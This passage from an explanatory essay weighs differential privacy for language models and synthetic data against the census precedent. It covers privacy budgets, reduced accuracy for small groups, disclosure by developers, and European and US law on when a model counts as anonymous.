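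The other approach leaves the model unchanged and adds noise to its answers. Suppose a program puts 100 patients' notes into separate prompts, one patient per prompt, and asks the model for the next word of an artificial note. Sixty answers are "cough", 30 are "fever" and the other 10 are scattered among different words. The program adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5 to each word's total and writes down the word with the highest result, which will almost always be "cough". A rare drug name that only one patient's note suggests has almost no chance of being chosen.

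Each patient has one vote per word, so each word uses ρ = 1/(2 × 5²) = 0.02 of the privacy budget, and a note of 100 words uses ρ = 2. If the program uses a different group of patients for every note, no patient's budget has to cover more than one note. This approach works even when a developer can't retrain the model, but it needs many model calls for every word.

Synthetic data made with differential privacy resembles the census file of artificial person records. The maker uses the privacy-loss budget once, and anyone can then reuse the records, even to train another model, without further privacy loss. The Commerce Department now bans the Census Bureau from using synthetic data in new products, but the ban doesn't apply to hospitals or companies.

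However, the maker has less control than the Bureau had over which facts stay accurate. A language model learns whatever reduces its error on the average token, and the maker can't set aside part of the privacy budget for, say, the link between a drug and its side effects.

### How useful is the result?

The maker of a synthetic dataset can test how well the data works for planned uses. For example, a hospital that wants software to assign billing codes can train the software on synthetic notes and test it on real ones. Unplanned uses are harder to test, and there is little evidence about them.

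Ramesh and colleagues came close to running such a test. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles and had it write articles from their titles, much as a developer would to make synthetic text. Some articles covered AI products that didn't exist when GPT-J was pretrained. The table shows the percentage of claims that Wikipedia supported.

| Training | AI articles | Science articles |
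|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Private fine-tuning, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Private fine-tuning, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Private fine-tuning lost most of the improvement in factual accuracy that ordinary fine-tuning brought. On the AI articles, private fine-tuning kept about a fifth of the improvement at ε = 16 and none at ε = 8. Human raters found a larger difference. In the more accurate half of a sample of AI articles, they judged that the source text supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the private model's claims at ε = 16.

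A simple quality check such as perplexity could have missed these errors. On the science articles, the private model often had better perplexity but got fewer facts right, and it put false statements in place of the missing facts. In synthetic medical notes, such an error could pair a drug with a reaction no patient had. Someone using the notes to test software that finds dates might never notice, but someone studying side effects could reach a false conclusion.

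The dataset was small for private training, and a larger one should give better results. Repeating a fact across sequences also helps in principle, because the guarantee limits each sequence's influence separately. But when Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 30 invented facts, it learned none of them at ε ≤ 13, even those that appeared 900 times during training.

Gboard is a milder example of how usefulness depends on the task. Google reuses its next-word models for Smart Compose, a feature that suggests longer phrases, and the privacy guarantee carries over unchanged. In the Spanish model, next-word prediction had almost stopped improving after 1,240 rounds of training, but Smart Compose kept improving. It offered suggestions 4.2% more often than with the previous model after 1,240 rounds, and 9.5% more often after 1,900. If Google had tuned the model only for next-word prediction, it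 could have stopped early and had a smaller ρ, but Smart Compose would have been worse.

Earlier experiments with synthetic tables found that small groups usually lost the most accuracy. Few studies have tested whether the same is true of synthetic text from large language models. Daly and colleagues say that Google has begun to explore using its new training system for synthetic data, but they give no results.

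### What developers disclose

Google requires differential privacy for every new Gboard language model that it trains on users' data. It has made no similar promise for its general-purpose models, and its comparisons describe the ordinary Gemma models as non-private. In January 2025, McKenna and colleagues wrote that the largest models trained with differential privacy had hundreds of millions of parameters. The much larger commercial models of the time must therefore have been pretrained without it, unless a developer kept a major technical advance secret. Fine-tuning with differential privacy on customers' data would be easier to keep secret.

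Developers more often rely on protections without a mathematical guarantee, such as filtering and deduplication. Google's model card, *vaultgemma 1b*, says that automated tools filtered "certain personal information" out of the training data, as they had for Gemma 2. Such tools can find a phone number by its format, but they may miss a story that identifies someone without naming them. Deduplication removes repeated text, which models are more likely to memorise.

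These measures and other changes in training can reduce memorisation a great deal. It fell from one generation of Gemma models to the next without differential privacy. However, a low rate of memorisation in one test doesn't limit what a different attack could extract.

Developers can also keep a model on their own servers, block outputs that copy training text, and limit how many questions each user may ask. Researchers have still extracted long passages of books from commercial models with these protections. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, as Google did with VaultGemma, it can no longer enforce such limits, so any protection has to come from the training.

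A company's claim to have trained a model privately is also hard for outsiders to check. Google's new keyboard system partly solves this problem, because a phone uploads its data only if the programs allowed to read it are listed in a public log. Anyone can inspect the code of those programs, including the noise it adds, and one published example caps ρ at 0.58. The check still depends on protected hardware that has known security weaknesses. So far, Google has used the system only for models with up to 10 million parameters, about a hundredth the size of VaultGemma.

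## When the use is not known in advance

The developer of a general-purpose model has to choose a privacy-loss budget before anyone knows what people will ask it. The Census Bureau chose its budget knowing that states would use the redistricting data to draw districts, and it could allocate the budget to suit that use.

### What each extra question costs

Suppose an agency publishes k counts, and one person can change each of them by 1. If the agency divides a budget of ρ equally, each count gets ρ/k. Gaussian noise with variance σ² costs 1/(2σ²), so

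σ² = k/(2ρ)

The table shows the result for ρ = 1. The last column compares the noise with a count of 200 people.

| Number of counts | Variance of the noise in each | Standard deviation | As a share of 200 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 2.2 people | 1% |
| 100 | 50 | 7.1 people | 4% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 22 people | 11% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 71 people | 35% |

The agency has to divide the budget only among counts that can include the same person. It can use the full budget for each county's population count, because nobody lives in two counties. But questions about age, income, health and work all concern the same residents, so each new question leaves less of the budget for the others.

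An agency that knows which figures matter can do much better than an equal split of its privacy budget. Suppose it publishes 1,000 counts and spends half the budget on the ten most important. The standard deviation of the noise falls from 22 people to 3.2 in those ten counts and rises from 22 to 31 in the other 990. If the agency picks the wrong ten, most users are worse off than they would be with an equal split.

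The Bureau made this kind of choice when it gave blocks only 4% of its budget for data on people. Before the Bureau set the final budget, demographers and other users could comment on the demonstration data and point out what it had overlooked, but a developer can't consult users who don't exist yet.

### A model has no list of questions

Answering questions is post-processing, so a model trained with DP-SGD has the same ε after a billion answers as after none. The formula above therefore doesn't apply, but supporting a broad range of uses still limits the patterns the model can learn.

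Suppose a hospital has one record for each of 100,000 patients. A hundred of them took a certain drug, and 30 of those had a bad reaction. If the hospital expected questions about this drug, it could add noise to the number of reactions and publish the result with a privacy loss of ρ = 0.5. The noise would have a standard deviation of one person, so the published number would almost certainly be between 27 and 33.

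If the hospital instead trains a model on the records with DP-SGD, a batch of 1,000 includes about one patient who took the drug. DP-SGD limits the length of that patient's gradient to about the size of the noise it adds to each parameter. The model may therefore learn nothing about the reaction, although nobody decided that this drug mattered less than others. The hospital could collect more records about the drug, or fine-tune the model on the subject with a separate share of the privacy budget, but it would have to know in advance that someone would ask about the reaction.

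Average accuracy is a poor measure of such gaps. ImageNet has 1,000 categories of picture, and someone who needs only one can't tell from an average over all of them how well the model recognises it.

### What users can learn about a model's errors

Census users who work with the noisy measurements know the variance of the noise in each count and can correct for it. An AI developer can describe the noise in each training step just as exactly by publishing the noise multiplier, clipping limit, batch size and number of steps. But these settings don't give users a margin of error for a model's output, such as a diagnosis or a paragraph of text.

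The developer could train ten private models on the same records and compare their answers. If nine gave the same diagnosis, random noise would be unlikely to have caused any error in it. But publishing all ten models would use ten times as much ρ as publishing one. The models would also share any bias from clipping, so they could all give the same wrong answer. Comparing them with an ordinary model trained on the same records would help reveal that bias, but publishing the exact result of the comparison would break the privacy guarantee.

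A more practical substitute is to report test results by group. If the model is right about 80% of the time, the developer needs about 250 people from a group to measure the model's accuracy for that group to within five percentage points. Five characteristics with four possible values each produce 1,024 groups, so a full report would need more than 250,000 people, even if every group were the same size. Even if private training had harmed none of those groups, a statistical test with a 5% false alarm rate would flag about 50 of them.

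If the test records are confidential, the test results need protection too. Suppose the developer reports the number of correct answers for 1,000 overlapping groups with a total budget of ρ = 1. By the formula above, the noise in each number has a standard deviation of 22, which is 45 percentage points for a group of 50 people. Splitting the budget among many numbers therefore makes a detailed report on errors noisy, just as it does a detailed set of statistics.

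Another option is to promise a maximum error. One of the experts interviewed for *We Need a Standard* (2025), a study that proposes a privacy label for differential privacy, recommended a relative error of no more than 5% to 6%. An agency can check whether a count meets that limit. A developer can make a similar promise for a task with clear right answers, such as detecting pneumonia in adults over 65, but not for whatever a chatbot's users might ask.

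Retesting for each new use is the best of these substitutes, because the person doing the test knows the task and the population. A clinic that tests a model on its own patients also adds nothing to the privacy loss of the people in the training data. But a clinic with six patients from a small group will learn little about how the model performs for that group. If the model fails, the clinic usually can't repair it, and the developer would have to retrain it. Retraining on the same records would add to the privacy loss of the people in them.

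None of these methods reliably finds errors in groups that nobody thought to test. The census has an advantage because every published area has its own row in a table. When an early version of the 2020 system greatly inflated the population of Kalawao County, anyone comparing the tables could see the error, even without a particular interest in Kalawao. A model's errors for a small group become visible only when someone asks a relevant question and knows the right answer. The developer can search test results for clusters of mistakes, but only among characteristics recorded in the test data.

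### When European law treats a model as anonymous

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers information about identifiable people but not anonymous data. If a trained model counts as anonymous, its developer can share it without the duties that apply to personal data. Developers therefore have a strong reason to ask whether differential privacy is enough to make a model anonymous under the law.

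The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates Europe's privacy regulators, concluded in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that not every trained AI model is anonymous. A model qualifies only if two risks are insignificant for every person in the training data: that someone could extract personal data directly from the model, and that its answers could reveal such data, even by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data.

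The opinion lists differential privacy as an example of a technique regulators should look for, but no technique on its list is conclusive. Passing a test against known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. Regulators may also require more testing for a public model than for one that only a company's employees can use.

The EDPB accepts that a developer may not know a model's final purpose during training. It still expects some detail, such as the type of model, its expected functions and whether the developer plans to sell it. These details help a regulator judge whether the training is lawful, but the Bureau knew far more about how its redistricting data would be used.

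In September 2025, the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) clarified in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) that the same data can be personal for one organisation and not for another. The case, EDPS v SRB, arose after a Spanish bank failed. An EU agency collected comments from the bank's shareholders and creditors, replaced the writers' identities with codes, and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The court held that data coded in this way are not always personal for the recipient, but that the agency still had a duty to tell the writers about Deloitte, because it could identify them when it collected their comments.

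The principle matters for AI models, although the case wasn't about AI. A hospital that keeps its patients' records may be able to link a model's output to a patient when an outside user can't. The model could then be anonymous for the user but not for the hospital. Publishing the model makes anonymity harder to establish, because some people who download it may have other data that helps them link its output to patients.

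### The 2026 draft guidelines

The main European change in 2026 is a draft that explains how to test whether data are anonymous. The EDPB adopted it on July 7 to update advice from 2014, and the public could comment until October 30, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) set three criteria. Nobody should be able to isolate one person's record, link it to other data about that person, or use the data to infer something specific and meaningful about them. The last criterion matters most for models, which usually contain no separate records.

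To apply it, the draft suggests a comparison very similar to the definition of differential privacy. Take a dataset that includes a man called John Smith and a copy without data about him, and process both in the same way. If someone can infer a fact about John Smith only from the first result, the inference relies on his data. If the inference works equally well with both, it comes from general patterns, and the draft allows it. Dwork's example of the smoker whose premiums rise illustrates the same distinction.

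Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026), in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, point out that the draft nevertheless never mentions differential privacy. They ask under what conditions a formal guarantee could satisfy the inference criterion. The answer must depend partly on the unit of privacy, because the copy has to leave out everything about John Smith. VaultGemma's guarantee for a single sequence is too narrow for this comparison, and so is a guarantee that covers only what he wrote himself. The census guarantee fits better, because each resident has one record.

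The draft also requires the risk to be insignificant for every individual, not just on average. Differential privacy meets this requirement better than most tests because its limit applies to everyone. However, the draft doesn't count every correct guess as a failure. In one example, an analyst correctly infers one employee's salary with high confidence but can't tell whose salary it is, so the inference doesn't violate the criterion. Critics of the Bureau's simulated attack argued similarly that an intruder couldn't tell which matches were true. That argument is weaker against an attack that ranks its guesses by confidence.

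The EDPB doesn't say how large a change in someone's belief about John Smith would be significant. If the guarantee covers a patient's whole record and δ is negligible, an attacker's 1% suspicion that the patient has a certain disease can rise to at most 2.7% at ε = 1, 36% at ε = 4 and 97% at ε = 8. A regulator might accept the 2.7% limit, but the 97% limit is too weak to show that the risk is insignificant, so a developer who chose ε = 8 would need other evidence, such as failed attacks.

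That evidence has limits too. If an attack fails on all 1,000 people in a random sample, its true success rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 people in a dataset of a million. Brännvall and colleagues also give the example of a test that wrongly flags one record in a thousand. Among 1,000 training records, one flag would be expected by chance, and a few more would be hard to distinguish from chance. They want developers to check such tests on cases where the right answer is known, as laboratories do with their methods, and to report the smallest leak a test can detect.

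A proved ε can also allow far more leakage than any attack has shown, and the draft doesn't specify whether a regulator should use the proved limit or the leakage that attacks have shown.

### Values of ε in guidance and practice

None of these European documents sets an acceptable ε, and Brännvall and colleagues know of no data protection authority that has done so. American guidance doesn't set one either. When NIST published the final version of its guidelines in March 2025, Gary Howarth, who co-wrote them, said there was "no simple answer" to how to balance privacy and usefulness. Organisations have to decide on that balance each time they use the method.

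In the 2023 draft of those guidelines, NIST (2023) came closer to specifying a value for ε. It called ε ≤ 1 a conservative choice that gives strong protection in most cases, but said the effect of larger values is less clear and treated the choice of ε as an open research question. The guidelines are advice, so following them wouldn't by itself make a model lawful.

Under the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), a hospital can treat patient data as de-identified in two ways. It can remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most dates and detailed locations, as long as it doesn't know that the remaining information could identify someone. Or it can have a qualified expert determine and document that the risk of identification is "very small". Neither method requires differential privacy or specifies a value of ε.

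The list of identifiers addresses a known attack. In 1997, Latanya Sweeney, a privacy researcher, used voter records to find the Massachusetts governor's entry in a supposedly anonymous medical database. She later found that ZIP code, birth date and sex were enough to identify 87% of Americans, as NIST recounts. Removing full birth dates and ZIP codes makes this attack harder, but a doctor's notes can still contain a detailed medical history. An expert could use an ε as evidence about a model trained on those notes, but would still have to assess the notes, the model and its likely users.

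Experts disagree about suitable values of ε. Those interviewed for *We Need a Standard* said common values ranged from 0.001 to 20. Several preferred ε ≤ 4, and one said that anything above 10 was "basically no privacy". Another thought that up to 20 might be acceptable for data with many characteristics. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) argues that the same ε can leave people more exposed in one dataset than in another.

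*Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (Cyffers, 2025) uses an example to show that the effect of ε on accuracy depends on the number of possible answers. Suppose a survey program reports a person's true answer with probability e^ε/(K − 1 + e^ε), where K is the number of possible answers, and otherwise reports one of the others at random. With a yes-or-no question and ε = 1.1, it reports the truth 75% of the time. If the question is which of 3,790 emoji the person likes best, the same ε makes the report wrong 99.92% of the time. Getting back to 75% accuracy would require an ε of about 9.3.

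Cyffers concludes that the real difficulty is judging privacy risk in context, and that other methods only hide this difficulty. This is a fair defence of differential privacy, since a developer who only deletes names also accepts some risk without measuring it. But it doesn't help a regulator who must decide whether a particular model is lawful.

Without a standard, developers cite each other's choices. *A Robust Framework for Secure Cardiovascular Risk Prediction* (2026) defends an ε of about 13.4 partly by citing values of 8 for Apple's keyboard and 17.14 for the 2020 census. It reports that an ε below 1 typically makes predictions in such complex health tasks no better than guessing. That is a good reason to doubt that the same data can provide both strong privacy and a useful model, but it doesn't show that an ε of 13.4 is safe.

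The census is a poor precedent for such a choice. The ε of 17.14 covers only the data on people in the redistricting file, and the Bureau's committee chose the budget mainly by asking how much accuracy users needed. The law also required the Bureau to publish population counts, whereas nobody has to release a model that predicts heart disease. The Bureau's choice did not settle the question even within the Commerce Department, which has now banned noise from new products at any value of ε.

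### A developer can choose not to publish

The strongest objection to comparing models with the census is that a developer has more ways to reduce the risk. The Bureau has to count everyone and give states population figures for small areas. A hospital can leave its most sensitive records out of the training data or build a much simpler model. Brännvall and colleagues give the example of a formula with a few coefficients, based on data from several thousand patients. Such a model has little room to store anyone's details, so good documentation might be enough to show that the risk is low, without noise or simulated attacks.

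However, leaving out records has a drawback similar to that of suppression. If a hospital removes every note from its HIV clinic, it avoids the error that noise would add, and the model can't reveal what those notes contain. But the model also can't learn from them how to help patients with HIV.

A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can restrict its use, for example by limiting how many questions each account can ask or by returning only a label instead of detailed probabilities. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because an attacker can avoid the limit by opening many accounts, and some attacks work with labels alone.

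Testing a model is easier before it leaves a controlled setting. Brännvall and colleagues describe secure environments in which developers train a model on confidential data but can't take it out until a reviewer approves it. The reviewer can attack the model while the original records are still available and check which guesses are right. The Bureau's staff could also check their guesses against the original records when they attacked the 2010 tables, but those tables were already public.

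Finally, a developer can retrain a model. Google has replaced its keyboard models several times, while new census counts come only every ten years. If a hospital finds that its model fails for a group of patients, it can collect records from more such patients, whose privacy budget is still unspent, and try again. These differences make the census a weak guide for a narrow model on a company's own servers.

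The objection is much weaker once a developer publishes a model's parameters or a synthetic dataset, because anyone can then keep a copy until better attacks appear. Language models can already help link anonymous writing to its authors on a large scale, and the EDPB expects AI agents to make identification even easier. Under its draft, data that were once anonymous become personal again if the risk of identification grows too large, but reassessing the risk doesn't retrieve copies that people already have.

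Removing someone's data later has the same limitation. Suppose a patient withdraws consent after a company has released a model trained on her records. The company can retrain at least part of the model without her records, which is expensive for a large model. Or it can try to erase her influence by adjusting the parameters, a process called unlearning, but it has to test whether the adjustment worked. Neither method changes the copies that other people have already downloaded. Brännvall and colleagues add that removing some records can leave other people more exposed.

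For public releases, a proved limit protects against future attacks as well as known ones, which access controls and later repairs can't do. But the errors that come with that protection can't be recalled either. If a developer discovers years later that a differentially private model works badly for speakers of one dialect, it can publish a better version, but the old one may still be running in products whose makers never hear about the problem.
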